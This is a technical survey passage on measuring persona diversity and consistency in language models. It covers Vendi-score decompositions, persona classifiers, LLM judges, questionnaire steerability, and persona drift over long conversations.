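Suppose a model writes ten texts, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.8. All ten share one common direction, whose eigenvalue in K is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The other nine directions have 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 each. After division by 10 there is one eigenvalue of 0.82 and nine of 0.02, so the Vendi score is exp(0.163 + 0.704) ≈ 2.4. If the same model writes more texts, equally similar to one another, the score changes:

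| Texts | Largest eigenvalue | Each of the others | Order 0.1 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 8.8 | 2.4 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 0.802 | 0.002 | 84 | 4.1 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.8002 | 0.0002 | 837 | 6.6 | 1.56 |

The order-1 score has nearly tripled, although the model hasn't become more diverse. The small eigenvalues always add up to about a fifth of the total, and each new text splits that fifth among more eigenvalues, which raises the entropy. At order 0.1, the score is close to the number of texts. The order-2 score barely changes because it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum equals the average squared similarity over all pairs of texts (including each text paired with itself), which settles quickly as texts are added.

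In practice, similarities are less regular than this. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) tested real data, mostly image collections. With cosine similarity, the number of nonzero eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, so the score has to stop growing. For photographs in a 768-dimensional embedding, the order-1 score had nearly settled at 5,000 samples. The paper also tested the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel has no such limit, and the order-1 score was still growing at 20,000 samples. Much larger samples are impractical because computing time grows with the cube of the sample size.

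Friedman and Dieng cited a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Ospanov and Farnia reply that this guarantee may be uninformative at the sample sizes people use. For order 2 and above, they prove a guarantee of the same form that holds for every kernel. For order 1, they propose a truncated score, which keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and spreads the remainder evenly over them. The truncated score converges with a number of samples proportional to t.

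Two Vendi scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of texts. A score of 4.1 for one checkpoint and 2.4 for another could differ entirely because of sample size. Nielsen and colleagues had this problem with the virus data, where the number of sequences per week ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands. They calculated every score on subsets of 100 sequences and averaged over several subsets when a week had enough sequences. The same procedure works for texts. It makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't give the score that an unlimited sample would have.

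Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, because these orders are sensitive to rare items. That advice is risky for personas. Low orders would detect rare voices most easily, but they also depend most on the number of texts and on trivial differences in wording. With a few hundred texts, order 2 is safer, although it nearly ignores voices that seldom appear.

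### Why one pooled score cannot count personas

Even with equal samples, a single Vendi score for all the answers mixes within-persona and between-persona diversity, just as the variance of pooled ratings does. The pooled score is 2 for two personas that each repeat a different answer, but 5 for two indistinguishable personas that both draw evenly on the same five answers.

The same confusion arises with any model that responds to prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2024) separates variety due to differences between prompts from variety the model adds itself. In one experiment, an image generator drew up to ten kinds of animal. One set of prompts named the animal ("a fox is rolling in the grass") and the other left the choice to the model ("an animal is rolling in the grass"). The ordinary Vendi score rose with the number of kinds in both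 cases. The conditional score rose clearly when the model chose the animals, but only slightly when the prompts named them.

Jalali and colleagues mostly want to know how much variety the model adds, and they treat the effect of the prompts as something to remove. Persona research needs the part they remove, because the persona description is the prompt. Fortunately, their method yields both parts. It uses two similarity tables, K_X for the outputs and K_T for the prompts. Multiplying them entry by entry (written K_X ⊙ K_T) gives a table in which two items are similar only if both their outputs and their prompts are. With H for the entropy of a table's eigenvalues after division by n, the definitions are:

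Conditional-Vendi = exp(H(K_X ⊙ K_T) − H(K_T))

Information-Vendi = exp(H(K_X) + H(K_T) − H(K_X ⊙ K_T))

Conditional-Vendi measures the variety that remains among outputs with similar prompts, and Information-Vendi measures how closely the outputs depend on the prompts. Their product is the ordinary Vendi score, exp(H(K_X)). When Jalali and colleagues replaced a growing share of generated images with random ones, Information-Vendi fell, as it should.

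### A between-persona effective number

Suppose m personas each wrote the same number of texts, and let K_T contain 1 for two texts by the same persona and 0 for two texts by different personas. Then K_T/n has m nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to 1/m, so H(K_T) = log m.

Multiplying K_X by K_T entry by entry sets every similarity between different personas to zero and leaves m separate blocks, one per persona. The eigenvalues of the whole are then those of the individual personas, each divided by m. If Hᵢ is the entropy of persona i's texts taken alone, this gives

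H(K_X ⊙ K_T) = log m + (H₁ + … + Hₘ)/m

Subtracting log m leaves the mean of the within-persona entropies. The pooled score therefore splits into two factors:

within-persona number = exp(mean of Hᵢ)

between-persona number = exp(H(K_X) − mean of Hᵢ)

The within-persona number is the geometric mean of the personas' separate Vendi scores. The between-persona number is Information-Vendi with persona labels as the prompts. It is 1 if every persona gives the same distribution of answers, and m if different personas' answers have nothing in common.

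Jalali and colleagues define the two scores. Using persona labels and interpreting Information-Vendi as a number of personas are extensions of their method. In their experiments, they compute K_T from prompt embeddings, so two prompts can be partly similar. For that setting, they prove that a truncated Conditional-Vendi is close to the weighted geometric mean of the scores within groups of prompts, provided the groups are compact and far apart. With persona labels, the groups are perfectly separate, and Conditional-Vendi equals this mean exactly. This follows from a property that Friedman and Dieng prove for groups with no similarity between them.

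Whether K_T is built from persona labels or from embeddings of the descriptions affects how the scores should be interpreted. Jalali and colleagues got an Information-Vendi score of 2.97 on artificial data with a single cluster of prompts, because outputs still varied with small differences between the prompts. With labels, a single persona always gives a between-persona number of 1. With embeddings, a retired sergeant and a retired army cook might count as nearly the same prompt, and much of the difference between their answers would move from the between-persona number to the within-persona one.

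The two cases from before now come out as they should, and two more show what happens in between:

| Case | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two personas, each repeating one answer of its own | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Two personas, both using the same five answers | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Two personas, each with five answers of its own | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Two personas, with five answers each, four of them shared | 5.7 | 5 | 1.15 |

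Raising the temperature could increase a pooled score without making any persona more distinct, which is a practical reason to split the score. Jalali and colleagues had Llama 2 write 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures. Conditional-Vendi rose from 45.4 at a temperature of 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3, meaning that the stories became more varied for similar prompts.

### Sample size again

The between-persona number is also biased upward, because the total comes from all the texts and each within-persona score comes from only a few. Suppose ten personas write ten texts each, and any two of the 100 texts have a similarity of 0.8, whether or not the same persona wrote them. The personas make no difference, so the between-persona number should be 1. But the total for all 100 texts is 4.1 and the score for each persona's ten texts is 2.4, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.7.

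The error is largest for a model that ignores the persona and produces a wholly new answer every time. With 1,144 personas and three answers each, as in the self-introductions that Xiao and colleagues collected, such a model would have a total of 3,432, a within-persona number of 3 and a between-persona number of 1,144, so it would seem to sustain every persona. The problem is worse with one answer per persona, because the within-persona number is then always 1 and all the variety is attributed to the personas.

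One safeguard is to shuffle the persona labels among the texts and calculate the number again. In the example with ten personas the shuffled labels also give 1.7, which shows that the real labels carry no information. Another is to use order 2, for which Jalali and colleagues define conditional scores as well. With persona labels, their formula for the order-2 Information score reduces to a simple ratio:

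between-persona number, order 2 = (average squared similarity of same-persona pairs) / (average squared similarity of all pairs)

In the example this is 0.676/0.6436 = 1.05, much closer to 1. The remaining bias comes from pairing each text with itself. If we leave those pairs out, both averages are 0.64 and the ratio is exactly 1.

More texts also help, but the order-1 score needs a great many. Jalali and colleagues prove an error bound for the conditional score that depends on the number of output dimensions times the number of prompt dimensions. With two 512-dimensional embeddings, the product is about 260,000, and in their tests the untruncated score hadn't settled at 25,000 samples. The order-2 score settled before 15,000 samples, as did the truncated score with t = 10,000. Persona labels have one dimension per persona, so 100 personas and a 768-dimensional text embedding give a product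 of 76,800.

### Character or topic

The discussion so far takes the similarities as given, but they determine what the Vendi score measures. Friedman and Dieng warn that an oversensitive kernel makes every set look diverse and an insensitive one makes every set look uniform. For the three questionnaire profiles from the discussion of coverage, a Gaussian kernel gives a Vendi score of 3.0 if σ is 1, 2.3 if σ is 3, and 1.2 if σ is 10. Jalali and colleagues choose the smallest σ at which repeated evaluations give nearly the same score, which makes the result stable but doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing.

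The choice of kernel can also reverse a ranking. Friedman and Dieng scored two generators of bedroom pictures with a kernel based on an object-recognition network and a kernel based on raw pixels. StyleGAN scored higher than ADM with the object-recognition kernel (8.76 against 7.97) but lower with the pixel kernel (3.09 against 3.27). In a similar comparison on pictures of cats, the main directions of the object-recognition kernel corresponded to breeds, and those of the pixel kernel to brightness and colour.

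A kernel that compares texts may measure their subject matter rather than the personas that wrote them. Suppose the sergeant and the musician each write one text about gardening and one about taxes. The table shows the scores for these four texts under three kernels.

| Two texts are similar if they share | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The character | 2 | 1 | 2 |
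| Either one (0.5), or both (1) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Every row uses the same texts. The topic kernel does not distinguish the two personas, because both wrote about the same two subjects. If each persona writes only about its own subject, the same kernel gives a between-persona number of 2, even if both write in the same voice.

Asking every persona the same questions prevents the questions from creating differences between personas, but a nurse can still mention hospitals in an answer about gardening. Whether that difference should count depends on the purpose of the measurement. It belongs in a simulated survey, where what a nurse brings up is part of who she is, but it is weak evidence that a model can keep up a distinct manner of speaking.

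A kernel based on wording isn't necessarily better. Friedman and Dieng used the overlap in short word sequences to score sets of five captions, each set written by different people for the same picture. The average score was 4.88 out of 5, which means the captions counted as almost entirely different. Two answers from one persona could also share few word sequences, which would inflate the within-persona number.

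We can check a kernel before relying on it. The sergeant on gardening should be more similar to the sergeant on taxes than to the musician on gardening. If it's the other way round for most personas and topics, the kernel mainly measures topic. We can also check what similarity the kernel gives unrelated texts. If an embedding gives any two English paragraphs a similarity of 0.8, then 100 texts by 100 different people would score only 4.1, and a score of 4 for a model would not be a sign of collapse. Texts by real people in the same format would provide a benchmark, but the method would then need human data.

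Another option is to build the kernel from a classifier. Friedman and Dieng do this for images of handwritten digits. The classifier gives each image x a probability p(y|x) for every possible label y, and the similarity of two images is

k(x, x′) = Σ_y √(p(y|x) × p(y|x′))

With persona names as the labels, two texts would be similar if the classifier attributed them to the same personas. If it gave one text a 90% chance of being the sergeant's and a 10% chance of being the musician's, and another text the reverse, their similarity would be 2 × √0.09 = 0.6. Differences that the classifier ignores would no longer affect the score. But the quality of the kernel would depend on the evidence the classifier uses. If it recognised the nurse by the word "hospital", differences in topic would affect the score again.

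## Can a classifier tell which persona produced a text?

If a classifier can tell the texts a model wrote as a sergeant from those it wrote as a musician, the model must have written them differently. Researchers have used this idea to test whether models adopt the personas they are assigned. Some train a classifier on texts whose persona they know. Others ask a language model to match a text to one of several persona descriptions. A third approach measures how far a persona prompt shifts the model's answers to a questionnaire, and needs no free text.

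### A classifier trained on simulated posts

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a small social network whose members are all language models. They took the personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Each run had 20, 30 or 40 agents and used two to four models, drawn from five open-weight models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. They rotated the models among the personas over 214 runs, so each persona's texts come from several models and a classifier can't identify a persona just by recognising the model behind it.

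The runs produced 145,090 posts and comments by 43 personas. Roytburg and Ippolito represented each text by its words, word pairs and short character sequences, giving more weight to those that occur in few texts. They trained a logistic regression, which learns how strongly each of these features points to each persona, adds up the evidence in a new text and picks the persona with the highest total. They tested it only on texts it had not been trained on.

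The classifier picked the right persona 32.6% of the time. Random guesses among 43 personas would be right 2.3% of the time, although always naming the persona with the most text would do better if some personas wrote much more than others. The same method identified which model wrote a text with 92% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Its accuracy was 90% on personas absent from its training data.

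Changing the model also altered the wording more than changing the persona did. Roytburg and Ippolito averaged the texts for each combination of model and persona, then found the other combination most similar to it. In 92% of cases, this was the same model playing a different persona. The personas could still have been distinct, because a model's verbal habits can appear in all its characters. GLM-4, for example, used "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply" unusually often.

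Training and testing the classifier on one model's texts at a time removes this source of confusion. Accuracy was then 50.8% for Gemma-4-31B, 42.7% for Magistral-Small, 33.6% for gpt-oss-20b, 30.7% for GLM-4-32B and 22.3% for Qwen3-32B. Although Qwen3-32B's accuracy was the lowest of the five, it had the highest fidelity of eight models on the personality questionnaire used by Xiao and colleagues. Apparently, a model's personas can differ sharply on a rating scale and much less clearly in its posts.

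### Topic, style and copied wording

The classifier seems to identify personas mostly by subject matter. Roytburg and Ippolito joined each agent's posts from a run into one document and compared several ways of representing it. The classifier identified the persona 73% of the time with word features, and 76% and 83% of the time with two general-purpose embeddings. With an embedding designed to capture style, it did so only 22% of the time. That embedding still identified the model 76% of the time, almost as often as the other representations, so the low persona score isn't simply due to a poor embedding. They conclude that a model's identity shows in its style and a persona's in its topics.

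Even 22% is well above chance, so the personas may differ a little in style as well. Some of that signal could still come from topic, because an embedding trained to capture style may also capture some subject matter.

The prompts also gave the models plenty of wording to copy. Each contained the persona's name, its biography and up to five of its earlier posts, each about 500 characters long. One persona's biography mentions security audits and code optimization, and a sample post discusses the technical standard ERC-4337. A model that repeated "ERC-4337" would make this persona easy to identify without having adopted its views or manner. At every turn, the prompt also repeated the persona's name and biography and included some of the model's own recent posts, so a model that copied a phrase once could easily use it again.

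Two changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations. Researchers could test for topic by training the classifier on every persona's answers about gardening and testing it on their answers about taxes. They could test for copying by describing each persona in two wordings, then training the classifier on texts generated from one wording and testing it on texts generated from the other. If the classifier remained accurate after both changes, that would be much better evidence of a distinct character.

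### Turning accuracy into a number of personas

Accuracy depends on the number of personas to choose from, so 33% is a much stronger result among 43 personas than among five. Information theory offers a common scale for comparing such results. Roytburg and Ippolito did not report the calculation below, which is an illustration that assumes all 43 personas are equally frequent.

Before we read a text, our uncertainty about its persona is log 43 = 3.76 nats, where a nat is the unit of entropy when we use natural logarithms. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain once we know the classifier's guess. If e is the error rate and M the number of personas, then

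remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e × log(M − 1)

with h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). The first term is our uncertainty about whether the guess is right. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, there are M − 1 personas left, and our uncertainty among them is at most log(M − 1).

An accuracy of 32.6% means that e = 0.674. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The remaining uncertainty is at most 0.63 + 0.674 × 3.74 = 3.15 nats.
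2. The text therefore gives us at least 3.76 − 3.15 = 0.61 nats of information about the persona.
3. The corresponding effective number is exp(0.61) ≈ 1.8.

One text therefore carries at least as much information about its persona as it would if there were 1.8 personas that we could always tell apart. This number is closely related to the between-persona number from the Vendi score. If any two texts were either identical or completely different, the between-persona number would equal the exponential of the information a text carries about its persona.

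The same formula gives the following minimums for the other results, again assuming 43 equally frequent personas:

| Evidence | Accuracy | Information, at least (nats) | Personas, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text, all models | 32.6% | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| One text, Qwen3-32B only | 22.3% | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| One text, Gemma-4-31B only | 50.8% | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| An agent's posts, style embedding | 22% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
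| An agent's posts, word features | 73% | 2.17 | 8.7 |
| An agent's posts, best general embedding | 83% | 2.67 | 14.4 |

The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case, in which errors are spread evenly over all the wrong personas. In practice, a classifier is more likely to confuse a retired sergeant with a retired army cook than with a street musician. A confusion matrix records this by counting how often the classifier gives each answer for each true persona.

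Suppose there are four personas: two soldiers (the sergeant and the cook) and two performers (the musician and a busker). The classifier always identifies the right pair but guesses at random within it. Its accuracy is 50%, from which Fano's inequality gives at least 1.2 personas. The confusion matrix also shows that the classifier never mixes up the two pairs, and the information calculated from it gives exactly 2. The difference can be much larger with 43 personas. If the classifier only ever confused each persona with one particular other, an accuracy of 32.6% would correspond to about 23 personas, while Fano's inequality would give at least 1.8.

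Even the full matrix gives only a lower bound on the information, because it records the classifier's guesses but not its confidence in them. A text that the classifier attributes to the sergeant with 95% confidence counts the same as one that it attributes to him with 30%. We can include the confidence by averaging −log p over held-out texts, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true persona. This average is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from log 43 gives another lower bound on the information. A better classifier might also find differences that word counts miss.

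Giving the classifier several texts per persona also raises the number, as the results for joined posts suggest. Part of that increase may instead come from leaving comments out of the joined documents, since a comment has to follow the subject of someone else's post. More text cannot take the number above 43, but it can bring it close to 43 even if the personas hardly differ. Similarly, ten tosses are too few to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that lands heads 51% of the time, but a million are enough. A number of personas measured this way therefore means little unless we know how much text the classifier had.

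### Classifiers trained on real speakers

A classifier trained on a model's own texts can tell personas apart by any consistent difference between them, even one unrelated to their descriptions. If a model always gave the sergeant short sentences and the musician long ones, the classifier would do well even if the real people did the opposite. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) avoids this problem by training its classifiers on the words of the people the model is supposed to imitate.

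They transcribed public video meetings of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. Language models then played the participants in simulated meetings. The prompts described each person's views and manner, quoted things they had said and gave statistics such as how often they asked questions. The models were Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and gpt-oss-120b, which is larger than most models used in this field.

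Merrill and Srivastava use two scores, the fool rate and speaker attribution. For the fool rate, they train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each person to distinguish that person's real utterances from everyone else's. The fool rate is the share of the utterances the model generates as that person that the classifier labels as genuine. For speaker attribution, a single classifier assigns each utterance to one of the speakers in the setting, and the score is the share assigned to the intended speaker.

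Speaker attribution is better evidence than the fool rate that a model keeps several personas apart, because a generic voice can score well on the fool rate. Suppose a model writes the same polite prose for all seven members of a school board. All seven yes-or-no classifiers might accept it, giving a fool rate of 100%. The attribution classifier, which has to assign each text to one member, would be right only about one time in seven.

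| | Fool rate, prompt only | Fool rate, fine-tuned | Attribution, prompt only | Attribution, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 51% | 16% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38% | 58% | 20% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 33% | 56% | 15% | 31% |

The classifiers chose among six, seven or eight speakers, so random guesses would score between 13% and 17% on attribution. Models given only a detailed prompt did little better than that. Fine-tuning on the transcripts helped, but the results varied considerably between the three settings. The fine-tuning results also show what further training can add, not how many personas the original checkpoint can adopt from a description.

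The classifier's accuracy on real speech sets a practical ceiling well below 100%. Merrill and Srivastava exclude speakers whom the classifier can't recognise reliably. For the remaining speakers, its accuracy on unseen real utterances averages about 65% across the reported results. The best fine-tuned score in the table is less than half that. Part of the gap may come from differences in topic, since a classifier that associates a judge with certain legal questions may fail when the simulated hearing is about something else.

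Crowdworkers who saw a real excerpt beside a simulated one picked the real one 45.5% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A simulated meeting can evidently seem real to strangers even though its speakers are hard to identify. Running the same classifiers separately on the early and late parts of a meeting is one way to measure how long a persona lasts.

### Language models as judges

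A language model judge needs no training texts, which makes it practical for large sets of personas. Researchers can show it an answer and several persona descriptions, ask which one fits best, and tell it to ignore the topic. Lu and colleagues also use a language model to judge role-play in their study of the Assistant Axis. But a wrong answer from the judge may mean either that the model played the persona badly or that the judge failed to recognise it.

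*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on dialogue written by people, for which the right answer is known. The judge reads one line from a named character and a reply from an unnamed one, then assigns probabilities to four possible speakers, each with a detailed profile. Most of the dialogue comes from 771 English novels and from Chinese screenplays, for which Zhou and colleagues chose wrong candidates whose profiles closely resembled that of the right one. A smaller part comes from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels, and it has five candidates instead of four.

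The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0% and GPT-4o 40.9%. Twenty students averaged 90.8%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current judges.

The gap between models and people is probably real, but the 69% and 91% accuracies were not measured on the same set of dialogues. Zhou and colleagues began with more than 110,000 dialogues and kept the 28,565 for which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer a probability of no more than 50%. These cases were therefore selected to be hard for models, and a judge would presumably do better on ordinary ones. The students saw just 50 dialogues, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues regard this choice as conservative, since people did well even where a strong model failed.

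Many of the dialogues also test whether the judge can infer the speaker from the situation. In one, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies to Harry by name. A reader can infer that the speaker is Ron. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 75% because the reply seemed too measured for Ron. It relied on the manner of speaking, which is what we would want in a test of persona range, and did not use the evidence from the situation. A persona's answer to a survey question contains no such evidence, so accuracy on these dialogues is only a rough guide to how well a judge would recognise personas from survey answers.

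Training a judge on role-play doesn't seem to help. Two versions of ByteDance's Doubao model fine-tuned on characters did worse than the versions they came from. Extended reasoning looked more promising. QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Any study of persona range would be wise to test the judge first on texts by real people in the same format. If the judge correctly identifies only 70% of those people, 70% may also be the highest score the model's personas can get.

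### Shifts in questionnaire answers

Questionnaires avoid the problem of interpreting free text. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measure how far a prompt can move a model along a trait such as agreeableness. They put one or more statements into the prompt as principles to live by, for example that treating people with kindness is important. They then ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. A "yes" to a friendly statement and a "no" to a hostile one both count as agreeable.

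The answers without any principles give the base profile, and the answers with them give the steered profile. Each profile is a curve showing how plausible each value is for the model's probability of giving an agreeable answer. Miehling and colleagues also calculate a ceiling, which is the profile that would result if every answer were agreeable, and a floor, which is the profile that would result if none were.

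To compare two profiles, they use the Wasserstein distance, W. If we picture each curve as a heap of sand, W is the smallest average distance that the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. The index for steering upwards is

steerability = [W(base, ceiling) − W(steered, ceiling)] / W(floor, ceiling)

The numerator measures how much closer the prompt has brought the model to the ceiling. The index is negative if the prompt moves the model away from the ceiling. For steering downwards, the floor and the ceiling swap.

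When every profile uses the same equally weighted questions, the index equals the change in the share of agreeable answers. Suppose a model gives 40 agreeable answers out of 50 when given no principles. A friendly principle raises the number to 47, so the upward index is 7/50 = 0.14. A hostile principle lowers it to 12, so the downward index is 28/50 = 0.56.

The prompt produced 70% of the possible change in both directions. Seven of the 10 answers that could still become agreeable did so, as did 28 of the 40 that could become disagreeable. The index makes this model look four times as steerable towards disagreeable answers as towards agreeable ones because it divides by the full distance from floor to ceiling. A model that starts near one end therefore can't score highly in that direction.

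Miehling and colleagues tested six small models on 32 traits. With one principle in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had an average index of 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards, and IBM's Granite-7B had 0.05 and 0.16. They conclude that many models are hard to steer and that the difficulty depends on the direction. The models' starting points could explain some of this asymmetry. Dividing each index by the room available in that direction would show how much asymmetry remains, though the result would be unstable for a model that starts very close to the limit.

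The index also has a questionnaire version of the copying problem, because a model told that it values being organized can infer that it should reject a statement about working haphazardly without taking on any wider character. However, Miehling and colleagues found similar shifts in some free answers. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama-3-8B first replied that it was a digital assistant with no personal interactions, but it said that it loved to stir the pot when the prompt included one callous principle.

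The benchmark moves one trait at a time, so a high index on every trait wouldn't establish a wide persona range. A persona combines many traits, and Miehling and colleagues cite work by Liu, Diab and Fried in which models were harder to steer towards unusual combinations. A model might be able to act kind, conservative or reckless when asked for one of these traits, but not when asked for all three at once.

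## How long does a model stay in character?

Most of the tests described so far cover single answers or short texts, but a model may answer the first question as a convincing retired sergeant and the twentieth as an ordinary assistant. Its instructions stay the same while the conversation grows. If the persona description is 200 tokens long and each exchange adds 300, the description makes up only about 3% of the model's input by the twentieth answer.

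*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites a hypothesis that models drift because of attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. As a conversation grows, the opening instructions get a smaller share of that influence. The mixture formula p(z|c) suggests another cause. The model's replies become part of the context c, so a bland reply makes a bland speaker more probable, which makes the next reply more likely to be bland too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

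### Mistaken identity in a fantasy game

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Am I Me or You?*, before today's assistants existed. They fine-tuned the dialogue model BlenderBot on about 8,500 dialogues from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game in which people converse in character. In one published example, a model playing a guest meets a thief and says that it is the thief. People held 100 conversations with the model and marked its mistakes. It confused its identity in 6.45% of its lines, and 35% of the conversations contained at least one such line. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, 74% of conversations with 20 lines from the model would contain at least one.

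To measure automatically whether a speaker stays in character, Shuster and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 427 characters was speaking a given line. It classified 92.8% of the human players' lines as in character. Some of the remaining lines could have come from either speaker, and some were greetings that gave no clue to who was speaking.

The preceding lines made it much easier for the classifier to tell the 427 characters apart. One version was right 10.4% of the time when it saw only the line itself and 87.3% of the time when it also saw the four preceding lines. Its accuracy was almost the same, 87.4%, when it had to choose only between the two people in the conversation. The preceding lines evidently reveal who those two people are, so the classifier only has to tell them apart. It is therefore good at detecting a model that takes over its partner's role, but its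 accuracy doesn't show that the 427 characters have distinct voices.

Shuster and colleagues also found that BlenderBot's score dropped sharply after the first couple of turns. It could read only the last 128 tokens, which soon no longer included the character description. However, a version that could read everything made slightly more mistakes, in 7.35% of lines. The best version processed the character information a second time before replying and chose among candidate replies with the classifier's help. It made mistakes in 2.23% of lines, compared with 1.34% for people.

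Human players' scores also declined gradually over the conversation, so a decline in a model's scores is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison.

### Three ways to lose a character

A model can return to its default assistant. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a few turns of therapy. They suspect that RLHF makes models too upbeat to play such people. (The default assistant can itself drift, which Lu and colleagues observed mostly in conversations about therapy and philosophy.)

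A model can also start to adopt its conversation partner's persona. In one dialogue from Abdulhai and colleagues, Deborah is a community liaison from West Virginia, and Emilia loves the landscape around Duluth. Emilia starts to call herself a community liaison, and Deborah then repeats Emilia's whole sentence, including the part about loving Duluth's parks. Within a few lines, they are saying almost the same thing.

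Finally, a model can contradict itself within the role. A sergeant might mention his two daughters in line 3 and say in line 15 that he never had children. If his description doesn't mention a family, both lines may fit it.

### Checking each line against the description and the conversation

Abdulhai and colleagues define three scores. A language model judge J gives 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they aren't. P is the persona description, and r₁ to r_T are the simulated person's lines:

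prompt-to-line consistency = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line consistency = 1/(T − 1) × Σₜ₌₂ [the lowest J(rᵢ, rₜ) for any earlier line i]

The first score is the share of lines that fit the description. The second is the share that don't contradict any earlier line. The third, Q&A consistency, is the share of multiple-choice questions about the description that the model answers correctly. The judge writes five questions, and the model answers them at each point in the conversation.

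Suppose a description says only that the sergeant is retired and respects authority. In four successive lines, he says that he served for 22 years, that he has two daughters, that he never had children, and that only fools follow orders. Only the last line contradicts the description, so prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4, or 0.75. Of the three lines after the first, only the one about never having children contradicts an earlier line, so line-to-line consistency is 2/3, or about 0.67.

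The scores respond differently to the three failures:

| Failure | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Between-persona number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the assistant | Falls | Can stay high | Falls |
| Drift towards the partner | Falls | Can stay high | Depends on the partners |
| Self-contradiction within the role | Can stay high | Falls | May hardly change |

Personas become more alike if they all talk to the same partner and drift towards that partner. If each has a different partner, they may lose their assigned characters but stay just as distinct from one another.

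Abdulhai and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B play a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner in an open-ended chat. The conversations had 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines. The table gives prompt-to-line consistency for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that the first 40 lines of a long conversation score the same as a 40-line conversation.

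| Role | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines | Lines 41–60 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Student | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Chat partner | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The patient declines more steeply than the averages suggest, because the score at 60 still includes the good early lines. A printed example suggests that the chat partner's apparent improvement comes from vague lines, which pass easily because the judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation. Ethan's description places him in Wisconsin, working for a brewery. He opens by claiming to come from the Pacific Northwest and to work in search and rescue, and the judge rejects his first two lines. It accepts the next three because they are general remarks about nature and community, although he is still talking about the invented job.

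Larger models have trouble with the patient too. In a sample of 30 conversations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.99 as a chat partner but 0.46 as a patient. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.97 and 0.64. A friendly chat partner is closer to the default assistant than a depressed patient is, so a test that uses only agreeable personas will probably overstate how well a model stays in character.

The judge's errors also affect these scores. One student's conversation scored 0.4 because the judge marked three of its five lines as contradictions, even though it wrote that each one fit the persona. In the open-ended chats, the judge agreed with people on about 75% of the prompt-to-line labels but only 50% of the Q&A labels.

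### Why a rigid template scores well

In open-ended chat, Mistral-7B scored 0.96 for prompt-to-line consistency, compared with 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B. Abdulhai and colleagues note that Llama's dialogue was much more diverse. This may have lowered its score, because a model that generates more details about a character has more chances to get one wrong.

One conversation shows how little a persona has to say to get a perfect score. Anaís is a bilingual social work student from Chicago who practises yoga and reads Pablo Neruda. In five lines she says, with small variations, that food connects people and cultures, and she twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story. She never contradicts her description, but she doesn't mention most of it either.

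In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with "As a nurse, I care about people", changing only the job for each persona. It would have perfect prompt-to-line and line-to-line consistency. If the jobs all differed, it would also do well on persona classification and intra-class correlation. To detect this kind of template, researchers can remove names and occupations before classifying the texts, ask about traits the persona hasn't mentioned, and report within-persona diversity alongside consistency.

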